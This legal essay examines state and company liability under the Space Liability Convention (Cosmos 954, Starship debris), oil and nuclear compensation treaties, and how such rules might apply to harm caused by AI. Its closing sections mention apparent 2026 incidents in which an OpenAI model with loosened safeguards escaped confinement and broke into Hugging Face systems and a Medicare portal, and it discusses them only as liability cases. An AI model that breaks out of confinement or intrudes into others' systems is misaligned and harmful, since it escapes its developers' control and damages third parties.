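The Convention defines "damage" as death, injury, other impairment of health, or loss of or damage to property. Its drafters had physical impact and perhaps contamination in mind. It is still unsettled whether the definition covers harm from a satellite's radio emissions, and harm done through software would raise the same difficulty. The launching state's own nationals cannot use the Convention against it, nor can foreigners who are taking part in the operation or whom it has invited to watch from nearby. In 2024 discarded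 hardware from the International Space Station crashed into a house in Florida, according to The Irish Times' *Watch the skies* (2026). The Convention would not have helped an American owner against the US government. Uninvolved foreigners can choose between the Convention and national law, as Perry explains in *To Boldly Go Where No Law Has Gone Before* (2025).

The Convention sets no upper limit on compensation. The launching state must restore the victim to the condition that would have existed without the damage, in accordance with "international law and the principles of justice and equity". Canada thought this standard too vague and wanted the law of the victim's own country to determine the amount, so that someone hit by a foreign satellite would not receive less than someone hurt in an ordinary accident. Canada was one of four states that abstained when the General Assembly approved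 the Convention by 93 votes to none (Schwartz and Berlin 1982, *After the Fall*).

The launching state owes compensation even if a company caused the damage. The state's domestic law determines whether it can recover that compensation from the company. The United States requires licensed launch companies to demonstrate "financial responsibility", which its regulations (eCFR) define as the ability to satisfy a liability obligation.

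### Making a claim

Only states can use the Convention's claims procedure, but the rules on which state may claim are looser than those of diplomatic protection. If the victim's state of nationality does not claim, the state where the damage occurred may do so. If neither claims, the state where the victim permanently resides may. A state could therefore claim for damage to a hospital on its territory owned by a company from a third country, which it normally cannot do under diplomatic protection. Victims do not have to try the launching state's courts first. If they do sue there, their government cannot claim under the Convention for the same damage while the suit is under way.

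A state has one year to file a claim, starting from the date of the damage or the date it identifies the launching state. If it did not know the relevant facts, the year starts when it learned them or when a diligent government should have. The deadline applies even if the state is still assessing the damage, but it can revise its claim until one year after the full extent is known.

The claim goes through diplomatic channels. If the two states have not settled within a year of the claimant giving notice that it has submitted its documents, either can demand a claims commission. Each state appoints one member, and the two states jointly choose a chairman. If they cannot agree on a chairman, either may ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint one. If a state refuses to appoint its own member, the chairman can decide the case alone, so a launching state cannot block the proceedings by staying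 away.

The launching state can still refuse to pay, because the commission's decision is binding only if both states have agreed to that. Otherwise the decision is a recommendation that they must consider in good faith. The commission must publish its decision with reasons, normally within a year, so a state that rejected it would have to do so openly. Pedrazzi considers this procedure the Convention's main weakness and describes it as a reinforced form of conciliation. No state has set up a commission.

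### A reactor over the Arctic

Cosmos 954 was a Soviet military satellite that tracked ships by radar, although the news agency TASS announced it as a scientific mission. Its radar needed a lot of power, but it had to fly low, where large solar panels would have created too much drag, so its designers gave it a small nuclear reactor. *The "Liability Convention" in a Clash with Practice* (Pietkiewicz, 2023) describes two safety systems. At the end of the mission, a rocket motor was meant to lift the reactor into a "burial" orbit 750 to 1,000 kilometres up, where it would stay for at least 250 years. If that failed, the reactor was meant to burn up on re-entry.

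Cosmos 954 went into orbit on 18 September 1977. Controllers lost command of it on 28 October, and the motor never fired. In January 1978 the United States twice asked the Soviet Union about the satellite. The Soviet Union did not warn Canada, but the United States warned Canada and other friendly governments on 18 January, and they kept the news from the public.

On 24 January 1978, Cosmos 954 broke up over northern Canada, scattering debris along a strip of about 600 kilometres from Great Slave Lake towards Baker Lake. Within minutes the United States offered help, and Canada accepted. Later that day, the Soviet ambassador told Canadian officials that any surviving parts might have come down near the Aleutian Islands, off Alaska, and that contamination on the ground would be insignificant. He also offered to send specialists, but the Canadians replied that they urgently needed answers to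 their questions about the reactor.

Canada had to ask repeatedly for technical information. In a note of 20 February, the Soviet embassy regretted that Canada was searching without Soviet specialists. It supplied some technical information on 21 March and more on 31 May, after the first and much larger phase of the search had ended. Schwartz and Berlin think the Soviet Union may have suspected that Canada was searching partly to learn how the satellite was built, but they found no sign that a substantial part of Canada's claimed costs was for intelligence.

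The search, called Operation Morning Light, began with aircraft carrying gamma-ray detectors, which had flown 608 sorties by late March. Instruments kept failing in the cold, and ground teams sometimes landed on frozen lakes and found nothing. The searchers recovered about 65 kilograms of debris. All but two of the fragments were radioactive, some lethally. A preliminary report that September concluded that the reactor had burned up and that its remains had settled as particles less than a millimetre across. In 1982, however, Schwartz and Berlin still described the whereabouts of much of the core as unknown.

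### The bill and the date of the claim

Canada's Statement of Claim sets out the costs in Canadian dollars. JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981) reproduces the claim and the later agreement.

| Phase of the search | Dates in 1978 | Total cost | Amount claimed | Share claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 January to 20 April | $12,048,239.11 | $4,414,348.86 | 37% |
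| Second | 21 April to 15 October | $1,921,904.55 | $1,626,825.84 | 85% |
| **Both** | | **$13,970,143.66** | **$6,041,174.70** | **43%** |

Canada left out more than half of its costs because it claimed only what the crash had added to its normal spending, and it would have paid its soldiers and officials anyway. According to *Liability for Damage Caused by Space Debris* (1989), this followed from a strict reading of the Convention's standard, which only restores the victim to the position it would have been in without the damage. The International Court of Justice later took the same approach when it refused to compensate Costa Rica for the regular salaries of its officials. Canada also left out the cost of American help, about $3 million, and asked for no interest unless the case went to a claims commission.

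Canada filed its claim on 23 January 1979, though accounts of the case disagree about the date. Schwartz and Berlin give 23 March in their main text and 23 January in a footnote. The contemporary reprint of the documents, *Canada* (1979), dates the diplomatic note 23 January, and a newspaper carried NZPA's *Canada claims $4M for satellite hunt* two days later. The March date may come from confusion with a second note, dated 15 March, in which Canada sent the detailed costs of the second phase and a list of the debris.

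The difference would have mattered legally, because a first claim in late March would have missed the one-year limit by two months. Canada knew on the day of the crash whose satellite it was, so the limit expired on about 24 January 1979, roughly a day after Canada filed.

The March note also gave a slightly lower figure for the second-phase costs, so the well-known $6,041,174.70 is the original claim, not the final one. Cohen's *Canada settles with Russia for satellite crash* reported that the claim fell from $5.13 million to $5.12 million, apparently in US dollars.

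### What Canada argued

Canada relied on several legal grounds, "jointly and separately", so that the claim could succeed even if some of them failed. The main one was the Liability Convention, whose Article II made the Soviet Union absolutely liable as the launching state. Canada argued that the radioactive debris was "damage to property" because it had made part of the country unfit for use. It said the search and clean-up had been necessary to reduce that damage, as international law required of an injured state, and that Canadian law also required the work. Canada added that the Soviet Union had made matters worse by giving no warning and by answering Canada's questions late and incompletely.

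Canada also relied on Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty, the general provision on which the Convention builds. Its remaining grounds did not depend on a treaty. Canada argued that the satellite had violated its sovereignty merely by entering Canadian airspace, and also by causing harm in Canada and interfering with Canada's right to decide what happened on its territory. It also argued that absolute liability had become a general principle of law for all highly dangerous activities, particularly those using nuclear energy.

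The last argument would have had the widest consequences, because it would have required states to pay compensation for harm from dangerous technology even if they had joined no treaty. It has not prevailed. The International Law Commission found in 2006 that states have accepted this kind of liability for themselves almost exclusively for space activities.

The argument about mere entry was also weak. Schwartz and Berlin found practically no support for awarding damages when an object enters another country by accident and does no material harm. In 1935 the United States had paid Canada $25,000 for sinking the *I'm Alone*, a Canadian-registered ship that was smuggling liquor, but that sinking was deliberate. In its reply of 2 May 1979, the Soviet Union pointed out that the space treaties require states to help recover and return one another's astronauts and spacecraft, which suggests that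 the treaties tolerate unintended landings.

The Soviet Union could also have argued that the Convention excluded the other grounds. States had spent years negotiating a detailed compromise over liability for space objects, which would have had little point if a claimant could take the Convention's benefits and then use vaguer rules to escape its limits. Schwartz and Berlin think this argument would probably have succeeded. If it had, Canada would have needed to show that it had suffered "damage" as the Convention defines it.

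### Whether a clean-up is damage

Nobody was injured and no building was hit. The lawyer Peter Haanappel argued in 1978 that Canada had suffered no measurable damage to its environment. In his view, Canada had spent money to prevent damage, and the Convention's narrow definition of damage did not cover that spending.

Schwartz and Berlin reply that land is damaged when people can no longer safely use it as they did before, even if it looks the same. They argue that the cost of searching clean ground should count too, and imagine an army that wanders across a border while practising mine-laying and can't say where it left the mines. Even if searchers find only a few mines, nobody can safely use any of the land until they have checked all of it. The same reasoning would support a hospital's claim for the cost of checking every server after an intruder had corrupted a few.

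They would also allow recovery for pure prevention if the danger is clear and imminent. A man who digs a trench to stop a neighbour's fire from reaching his house should recover his costs, just like a man who puts out a fire that has already reached it. But they would not make launching states pay for a permanent emergency team a country keeps in case a satellite falls.

The mine example is Canada's best answer to Haanappel, but it depends on the search being reasonable. Much of the area was nearly uninhabited, and Soviet specialists had said the radiation would generally be safe for Canadians. But Canada could hardly have been expected to rely on that assurance when there were lethal fragments on the ground and the Soviet government had provided little information.

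In 1992 the UN General Assembly adopted principles on nuclear power sources in space. They provide that compensation under the Convention includes the properly documented costs of search, recovery and clean-up, and of help from other countries. Pedrazzi thinks this resolves the doubt, although the principles are not binding. They cover only nuclear-powered objects, so a government that spends heavily on searching for non-nuclear debris that has damaged nothing would still have to argue that the Convention covers its costs.

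### The three-million-dollar settlement

Talks did not begin until February 1980. The two sides reached a tentative agreement after further sessions in June and November, and signed a protocol in Moscow on 2 April 1981. Under its three short articles (Government of Canada, 1981), the Soviet Union was to pay 3 million Canadian dollars "in full and final settlement of all matters connected with" the satellite's disintegration, Canada was to accept the money on that basis, and the agreement took effect at once.

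The protocol doesn't mention the Liability Convention or contain any admission of liability. The payment was just under half of the original claim and about 21 percent of what the search had cost. In return, Canada gave up the right it had reserved to claim for damage discovered later, which was a significant concession because much of the core was still missing. According to Cohen, a Canadian official called the settlement "the best deal we could get."

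*Liability for Damage Caused by Space Debris* warns against treating the settlement sum as proof that the Convention provides poor compensation, because Canada also considered earlier lump-sum settlements, the value of prolonging the talks, and the politics surrounding them. The payment resembles an ex gratia one because the Soviet Union admitted no duty to make it, but it was made in response to a formal legal claim.

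### Whether the treaty worked

The Convention requires a claimant to start with diplomacy and provides a claims commission only if the talks fail, so the diplomatic settlement of the Cosmos 954 claim is not a sign that the Convention failed. Pietkiewicz nevertheless concludes that its provisions are "dead", pointing out that the protocol names no legal basis, nobody set up a commission, and diplomats resolved the dispute. He also says, wrongly, that Canada did not file under any particular legal norm. Canada's claim quotes Article II and applies it to the facts.

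The timing also suggests that the Convention had some influence. Canada could demand a commission if there was no settlement within a year of its notice that it had submitted its documents. The first session of talks took place just over a year after the January claim and a few weeks before the anniversary of the March documents. This may be a coincidence, and no published record shows why the Soviet Union agreed to talk then. But the Soviet government faced the prospect of a public award, with reasons, on a satellite it had presented as scientific.

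The Convention helped Canada most by making the cause of the accident irrelevant. The precise cause is still unknown. The no-harm rule would have required Canada to show that Soviet engineers or officials had been careless with a secret military satellite, and Canada had trouble getting answers even to basic questions about the fuel. Under the Convention, it had to show only that there was debris and where it came from, and Soviet representatives acknowledged both.

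The Convention was much less useful for setting the amount of compensation. No binding decision was available, so Canada had to weigh a guaranteed 3 million dollars against a longer dispute that might end in a recommendation. Without the treaty, the settlement might have been lower or might not have happened, but it is hard to separate the treaty's effect from Soviet political interests in a single case. Because the Soviet government owned the satellite and could hardly blame a company, the case also doesn't show whether a state would pay as readily for a private operator's accident.

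### Starship over the Caribbean

SpaceX launches test flights of its Starship rocket from Texas over the Caribbean. The seventh exploded on 16 January 2025, and pieces fell on and around the Turks and Caicos Islands, a British overseas territory. The Jamaica Observer's *US, UK probing Space X explosion debris affecting Turks and Caicos* (2025) reported minimal damage to property and several diverted flights. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, led an investigation with British and local authorities. Residents found debris on beaches and roads, and the accident damaged a car, according to ProPublica. The eighth test flight also exploded, seven weeks after the seventh.

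The damaged car is a simple case under the Convention. The United States is a launching state because the rocket took off from its territory, and a failed launch counts as a launch. Because the damage happened on the ground, the United States would be liable however carefully the FAA had supervised SpaceX. Britain could have presented a claim for the cost of the repair.

In May 2025 a British minister, Stephen Doughty, asked the US State Department to consider a different launch site or flight path for the next Starship or, failing that, a change in timing to reduce the danger and economic cost to British territories. He also asked for more information about safety measures and enough warning to inform the public. These requests concerned prevention, and ProPublica did not report any request for compensation. The FAA approved the flight, subject to completion of the investigation into the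 previous explosion, and enlarged the danger area for aircraft.

No British claim over the January accident has become public, and the one-year deadline for making one passed in January 2026, at least for damage that Britain knew about at the time. SpaceX may have paid the car's owner privately. The British government had little reason to start a formal dispute with its closest ally over one car.

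The greater danger is to aircraft. Three of the five Starship launches in 2025 ended in unexpected explosions, according to Salon's *We're too close to the debris* (2026). After one of them, a plane carrying 283 people ran low on fuel, and its pilot declared an emergency and crossed a debris zone to reach an airport. If a fragment had hit the plane, the United States would have been absolutely liable to the states of the foreign victims. Its liability for the cost of avoiding the debris is less certain. The example of the man who digs a trench would support a claim for the extra fuel, since the danger was real and immediate.

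The cost of closures planned before a launch would be harder to recover. Antilla's *Lancements spatiaux* reports that in November 2026 Jamaica's aviation authority prepared to suspend some departures from the country's three international airports because of a Starship flight. Passengers and airlines may lose time and money even if the rocket works perfectly. The Convention probably does not cover these losses, because delay alone is neither an injury nor damage to property. Yet private launches may impose such costs on neighbouring countries far more often than they drop anything on them.

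An injured government might argue under Article VI that the United States had supervised SpaceX too loosely. The FAA could have suspended or revoked the Starship licence after the failures but did not. The agreement for launches from Texas includes Mexico but no Caribbean country, according to La Nación's *Los cohetes de SpaceX están creando un nuevo dolor de cabeza*, although debris has fallen through the region's airspace. The FAA replied that it works with foreign air traffic organisations and that more than 1,150 commercial operations under its authority had not killed or injured any member of the public. Article VI does not specify how strict "continuing supervision" must be, so a tribunal would have to decide whether the FAA's supervision was enough.

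It would also need evidence to which the two governments do not have equal access. ProPublica's *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship* reports that the FAA has refused to release SpaceX's estimates of where the debris from three failed flights fell. The agency blacked out most of the company's accident reports, partly to protect confidential business information. Without those estimates, a claimant would find it much harder to prove careless supervision, though it would not need them to show that a piece of rocket had hit a car.

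### Debris without claims

Long before private rockets became common, governments did not always file claims when space debris fell on their territory. Before the American space station Skylab scattered wreckage across Australia in 1979, a NASA lawyer promised that the United States would pay for any proven damage. Nobody reported any, and Australia made no claim. In an earlier incident, American debris killed a Cuban cow, and students marched on the US embassy with cattle to demand compensation. Schwartz and Berlin found no sign that Cuba filed a legal claim.

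The US Space Force issued alerts for nearly 820 objects entering the atmosphere in 2025, up from 110 a decade earlier, according to The Irish Times. Part of a SpaceX rocket landed near a shopping mall in the Polish city of Poznań in early 2025, and a piece of SpaceX metal turned up on a Canadian farm in 2024. Thirteen rocket pieces have washed ashore in the Philippines in four years, most marked with Chinese characters or parts of the Chinese flag. Yet *From orbit to courtroom*, a 2025 article by the law firm Taylor Wessing, describes Cosmos 954 as the Convention's only precedent, and no state is publicly known to have filed a claim since.

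Most of these objects did little or no harm, and a government cannot claim under the Convention merely because debris is found on a beach. Future debris could do more harm. A study for the FAA estimated that falling pieces of SpaceX's satellites might cause one death or injury every two years by 2035, though SpaceX disputed the estimate. In January 2026 the FAA withdrew a proposed rule on disposing of orbital debris after the industry objected.

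Kenya may well have suffered damage it could claim for when a metal ring taller than a man fell on farmland in the village of Mukuku in December 2024. Residents say the impact damaged nearby homes. The authorities took months to confirm that the ring came from a French rocket that had carried an American television satellite into orbit more than 16 years earlier. France was clearly a launching state, and Kenya could argue that the United States was another because an American customer had procured the launch. Kenya would not have to prove that either state had been careless.

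The French foreign ministry said in 2026 that Kenya had not formally asked for compensation. Daniel Maanzo, the senator for the area, said the government had told residents that it first had to identify the ring's owner as the negligent party. The Convention does not require negligence. Its one-year limit on claims runs from the identification of the launching state, so Kenya may already be too late. The villagers cannot use the Convention's procedure themselves, but they could try to sue in a national court. They would have to find a court willing to hear the case and show that they had a claim under its law.

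## Treaties and courts that make the operator pay

Victims of a tanker spill or a nuclear accident are often better placed than the Kenyan villagers, because decades-old treaties specify which court hears their claims and which company pays. These treaties let people in another country collect compensation without their government accusing anyone.

### Oil spills from tankers

The International Oil Pollution Compensation (IOPC) Funds are intergovernmental bodies that pay victims of tanker spills when the shipowner's money runs out. IOPC Funds' *Explanatory Note* (2025) describes the scheme, which rests on two conventions of 1992. The tanker's registered owner is liable even if nobody was at fault. The owner can avoid liability only by proving that the damage was caused by war or a grave natural disaster, or wholly by an outsider's sabotage or the authorities' neglect of lights and other navigational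 aids. The liability convention directs claims to the owner and bars them against the crew, the pilot, the charterer, the ship's manager and salvors, so victims don't have to work out which of several firms made the mistake.

In return, the owner can normally cap what it pays. The cap is set in special drawing rights (SDR), an International Monetary Fund unit of account worth about $1.33 in March 2025. It is SDR 4.51 million for a ship of up to 5,000 units of gross tonnage, a measure of size, and rises by SDR 631 per extra unit, up to SDR 89.77 million. The owner of a 50,000-unit tanker would owe at most SDR 32.9 million, or about $44 million. An owner loses the cap if it personally caused the damage on purpose, or recklessly and knowing that damage would probably result. Any tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of persistent oil must have insurance, and victims can sue the insurer directly.

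The 1992 Fund pays compensation above the cap, up to a total of SDR 203 million ($270 million). An optional Supplementary Fund raises the total to SDR 750 million ($997 million), though no spill has yet needed it. Solomon Islands was due to join both funds on 27 November 2026, according to IOPC Funds (2026), which would bring the 1992 Fund to 123 members and the Supplementary Fund to 34. The money comes from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year. After the tanker *Marine Honour* spilled oil in Singapore in 2024, the 1992 Fund levied £30 million from them, about two pence a tonne.

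Victims sue in the country where the damage occurred, whatever flag the ship flies. Some of the *Marine Honour*'s oil reached Malaysia, where 137 fishers in Johor state claimed about 610,000 ringgit for property damage and lost income. Malaysia did not have to show that Singapore had supervised its port badly.

The scheme can work even when nobody can find the owner. In February 2024 the barge *Gulfstream* sank off Tobago, and its oil also reached the Dutch island of Bonaire. It had no insurer, and investigators still don't know for certain who owned it. Angola arrested the tug *Solo Creed* over a separate breach of its oil-field exclusion zones, but the tug escaped. IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) records 357 claims for $48.5 million over the spill, and payments of about 44 million Trinidad and Tobago dollars (roughly US$6.5 million) by the end of 2025. The Funds' director counts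 uninsured and unsafe ships, including the "dark fleet", as a risk to the system. Oil receivers have to pay more when more owners avoid insurance.

### Nuclear accidents

The main nuclear liability treaties are the Paris Convention of 1960, whose members are mostly European, and the Vienna Convention of 1963, which is open to states worldwide. Both make only the plant's operator liable, without proof of fault, so a victim cannot sue the firm that designed a faulty reactor. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives two reasons for this rule in *The 1997 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage*. Holding only the operator liable avoids long lawsuits over who was to blame, and it lets insurers concentrate their limited capacity on one policy instead of covering every supplier.

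Under the nuclear treaties, normally only the courts of the state where the accident happened can hear claims, which is the reverse of the rule for oil. A farmer harmed across the border therefore has to sue in the state where the accident happened. The IAEA points out that if courts in several countries were dividing the same limited sum, they might never manage to share it fairly.

Revisions in 1997 set the minimum a state must make available at SDR 300 million (about $400 million). National amounts vary widely. These are the figures for large power reactors in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators’ Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026). Some of its entries are many years old.

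| Country | Operator's liability | Required insurance or other security | Further money | Entry updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | €700 million | €700 million | Public funds up to €1.2 billion in total, then a €300 million shared fund | January 2022 |
| Germany | Unlimited | €2.5 billion | Public funds up to €2.5 billion; €300 million shared fund | February 2024 |
| Japan | Unlimited | ¥120 billion | Whatever parliament decides; SDR 117.9 million shared fund | January 2026 |
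| United States | $15.35 billion, plus a possible surcharge | $500 million, then up to $158 million from each of 94 reactors | Whatever Congress decides; SDR 117.9 million shared fund | January 2026 |
| China | 300 million yuan | 300 million yuan | 800 million yuan or more from the state | June 2011 |
| Russia | Unlimited | No amount specified | State money after the security runs out | June 2014 |

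The 1997 Convention on Supplementary Compensation provides a fund of SDR 117.9 million and reserves half of it for cross-border damage. The IAEA expected the fund to reach about SDR 300 million if enough states joined. The reserved half is now about $78 million, which would cover little of the damage from a serious nuclear accident.

Unlimited liability doesn't help victims if the operator cannot pay. *Liability for Nuclear Damage*, from the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, reports that people evacuated after the 2011 Fukushima accident had received more than ¥11 trillion by late 2025. That is over 90 times the financial security Japan requires operators to hold. The money came through a corporation the Japanese government had set up to support the operator, so the state financed compensation that the company was meant to pay.

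Both sets of treaties expressly cover the cost of reasonable measures to prevent damage, which avoids an argument that Canada faced over Cosmos 954. Under the oil convention, a government can recover those costs even if no oil escapes, provided there was a grave and imminent threat.

### The Commission's model for other hazards

The International Law Commission's *2006 Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* offer a general model for activities without a treaty of their own. The preamble recognises that accidents can happen even when the origin state has met its duties of prevention. Under the principles, the operator should normally still compensate the victims, without proof of fault. A state may limit the operator's liability, but then back-up money from industry or the state becomes more important. States should also open their courts to foreign victims and give them remedies as good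 as those available to domestic victims.

Under the International Law Commission's principles, whoever commands, controls or supervises an activity, and so benefits from it, should pay for the harm it causes. A laboratory running its own AI agent easily fits this description. The Commission refused to list the activities covered, partly because new technology would soon make any list out of date. But the principles apply only to harm through physical consequences, so the dispute over corrupted data arises here too. They are also non-binding, so a hospital could not sue on them unless a national law or a treaty put them into effect.

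### Chernobyl and the treaties few states joined

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. Governments across Europe restricted the sale of milk, vegetables and meat, and several compensated their own farmers. Britain kept restrictions on some sheep farms until 2012.

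No state brought a formal claim against the Soviet Union over the Chernobyl accident, and none obtained compensation from it. The Soviet Union had joined neither the Paris nor the Vienna Convention, so an injured state would have had to rely on customary law and prove a breach. Governments with their own reactors were probably reluctant to set a precedent. The conventions' rule that only the operator is liable would not have kept the Soviet government out of the dispute, because it owned the plant.

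States did agree quickly on a duty to give warning. Pemmaraju notes that two conventions followed the accident, one on early notification and one on assistance. States adopted both within five months. The notification convention requires a state to tell other states immediately if radiation from an accident may affect them, and to say what happened, when and where. It does not deal with compensation.

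Countries took much longer to agree on money. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation, adopted in 1997, came into force in 2015. A 2004 amendment that raised the Paris Convention's compensation amounts came into force in 2022. The amended convention has 16 parties and lets victims in some non-member countries claim, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear liability protocols ratified to strengthen compensation rights*. The Nuclear Energy Agency's table lists no liability convention for China or South Korea, which both have large nuclear industries.

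Liability treaties for other industries have been less successful. The Council of Europe's Lugano Convention of 1993 would have made operators of many dangerous activities strictly liable, but no state has ratified it. Only Hungary has ratified a 2003 protocol on industrial accidents that pollute shared rivers and lakes. States have been trying since 1996 to extend the oil model to chemicals and other hazardous cargoes through a convention that the IOPC Funds' director expects to come into force in 2027.

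Self-interest probably explains much of this record. A country that imports oil has a coast to protect and companies that can share the cost. A country upstream of its neighbours gains much less from a treaty on river pollution, because its companies would mostly be paying foreigners.

### The Trail smelter in an American court

Without a treaty, victims have to use ordinary law. In 2004, an American court considered pollution from the Trail smelter's slag, which the Trail arbitrators had not addressed, in *Pakootas v. Teck Cominco Metals*. The smelter had put at least 10 million tons of by-products containing lead, arsenic and mercury into the Columbia River. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had ordered its Canadian owner, Teck, to investigate the pollution downstream. Joseph Pakootas and Donald Michel, members of the Confederated Tribes of the Colville Reservation in Washington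 State, sued to enforce the order under the US hazardous-waste cleanup law.

Teck objected that American law did not govern what it did in Canada. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that the case was about poisons leaking from slag already in Washington. That year Teck also agreed with the EPA to pay for a study, and the agency withdrew its order, but the lawsuit continued. The appeals court later held that it had jurisdiction over Teck because the company knew its waste would reach Washington, and it upheld an award to the tribes of more than $8 million in investigation costs and legal fees. In 2019 the Supreme Court refused to hear Teck's appeal.

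In 2016, however, the appeals court ruled against the tribes on air pollution, holding that the clean-up law did not cover pollution that had left through the smelter's chimneys and settled on the ground. The law therefore covered the slag but not the fumes, which had led to compensation in the 1930s. Suing the company also did not keep governments out of the dispute, because Canada protested against the EPA's order.

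A foreign hospital could use similar reasoning to sue an AI developer in the hospital's own country, since its records were corrupted there. The court's jurisdiction over the developer would be harder to establish. Teck had used the same river for decades and knew where it flowed, whereas a developer could say that its agent had chosen the hospital without anyone's knowledge.

### The European Union's product rules

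The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes some of these claims easier. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software and AI systems. A manufacturer is liable for damage from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against its importer or authorised representative inside the EU and so avoid having to collect the money abroad.

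The directive also covers cases where only the company holds the logs. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

These rules would still not cover most of the 2026 incidents. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property, and lost or corrupted data. Property and data used only for professional purposes are excluded. A patient who received the wrong dose because of corrupted records could sue, but the hospital could not recover the cost of restoring the records. A manufacturer is also not liable for a product it never placed on the market or put into service. OpenAI never meant to release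 the model that entered the Medicare portal, so the directive would not have applied even if the portal had been in Europe. Each country's own law still governs fault-based claims, and in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposal that would have made such claims easier to bring in cases involving AI.

### Suing an AI developer in the United States

The obvious test case, a claim by Hugging Face against OpenAI, has not reached court. Hugging Face's chief executive said in July that the company would not sue for the time being. According to Keith (2026) in *Panel*, a report on a discussion in Washington that October, a negligence claim would require a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a recognised injury and a causal link between the failure and the injury.

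In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, Weil argues that proving the failure would be the main difficulty. The plaintiff would have to establish what reasonable care means when developers themselves cannot verify that a model is aligned, meaning that it pursues what they intend. Hugging Face could say that OpenAI was careless to relax the models' safeguards, but testing a less restricted model has benefits, and the choice may have been reasonable given what OpenAI knew at the time. Weil therefore wants strict liability, like the rule for people who keep wild animals.

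Others would rather keep the negligence test, under which a company is not liable for an accident nobody could have foreseen. That excuse has become weaker. In an AFP report carried by The Straits Times, the law professor Ryan Calo said that proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard" now that such incidents have begun to happen. The first company to have an accident may therefore escape liability where later ones would not.

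The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, think that running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and internet access could count as reckless. They cite the 1991 ruling that upheld Robert Morris's conviction over a self-replicating program that spread through university, government and military computers. But under the provision they rely on, recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access itself must be intentional. Morris deliberately released his program onto other people's machines, whereas OpenAI had tried to confine its models, which weakens the comparison. No court has decided how to judge intent when an AI system breaks into a computer.

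American software companies have long been hard to sue for other reasons too. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that most tort law, the law of civil wrongs, concerns physical harm, that the care a software developer owes is unsettled, and that customers sign away their claims. Those waivers would not affect a foreign hospital that was never a customer. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes one large provider's terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a clause can shift the cost between the provider and its customer, but it doesn't bind the hospital.

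Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case. Srinivasan (2026) writes in *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems* that the California law does not settle which company is liable when agents from three companies together cause harm and nobody chose to combine them. In October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a federal bill that would expose builders and business users of agents to civil and criminal liability for hacking.

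### Where private claims stop

Victims who win a judgment against a company with no money will collect little. OpenAI had identified itself and was solvent, as Weil points out, but the next agent might belong to a start-up with few assets. No treaty requires AI developers to carry insurance, and no fund would compensate victims as the oil fund did in the case of the *Gulfstream*. The Washington panel discussed compulsory insurance, modelled on the American nuclear scheme, as one way to fill the gap.

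The company's home courts may also decline to hear victims' claims. After the Bhopal disaster, India sued Union Carbide in New York, but in 1986 the judge ruled that the case belonged in India. India then claimed more than $3 billion in its own courts and settled in 1989 for $470 million.

If the victims win in their own country's courts instead, they may have to ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment. American courts generally enforce foreign awards of compensation that meet basic standards of fairness, but not foreign fines or penalties. Australia's planned penalties for AI companies would therefore work mainly against those with assets or business in Australia. Enforcement is even less certain between rival states, because their courts are seldom obliged to enforce each other's judgments.

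A company also cannot settle one government's complaint against another. OpenAI could apologise to Australia and pay for repairs, but it could not promise that the US government would regulate the next test or report the next escape. In the Trail Smelter case, the Canadian and US governments took over the dispute even though the smelter's owner had been paying farmers.

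## What a liability treaty for AI would have to settle

A treaty could give Australia a claim against the United States itself, which OpenAI's apology could not. Scholars have proposed parts of such a treaty, mostly by borrowing from other industries. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Ha-Chi Tran compares the main models. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the vaccine-sharing scheme Covax and two UN agencies ran funds that paid people injured by vaccines regardless of whether the manufacturer was at fault, even in countries with weak courts. In financial crises, governments have let the International Monetary Fund coordinate the response because delay would have hurt all of them. The nuclear treaties add public money to the operator's insurance. Environmental damage is the discouraging case because it builds up slowly and each government can hope that others will pay to prevent it.

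Tran expects AI to need a mixture of these schemes but does not propose a specific design, given how much the leading AI powers disagree. Any design would have to settle who pays, for which harms, up to what limit, and whose findings liability is based on.

### Which state answers

A rocket launch happens once, at a known site, usually under a licence, and investigators can often match the debris to the rocket. An AI model is a set of files that someone can copy, alter and run in another country without telling anyone. The state that "launched" it might be where the company trained it, where a data centre runs the copy, or where a user gave it a task. If all of these counted as launching states, dozens of governments could be liable for one popular model.

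In *Autonomizing Outer Space*, Li (2025) imagines a satellite that one state launches and another country's AI steers. The Liability Convention makes the launching state liable, but not the country whose AI steers the satellite. Li would extend liability to states that procure or control the AI, and to private companies. This would shift liability toward the people who can prevent an accident, but states would still have to agree on who controls a model that several parties have handled.

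There is a good case for making the developer's state liable. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) argues that developers alone should be liable for the worst AI accidents, because they can usually prevent these accidents most cheaply and users can do less as models become more autonomous. The paper is about companies, but the argument extends to their governments, which can inspect a laboratory before it releases a model.

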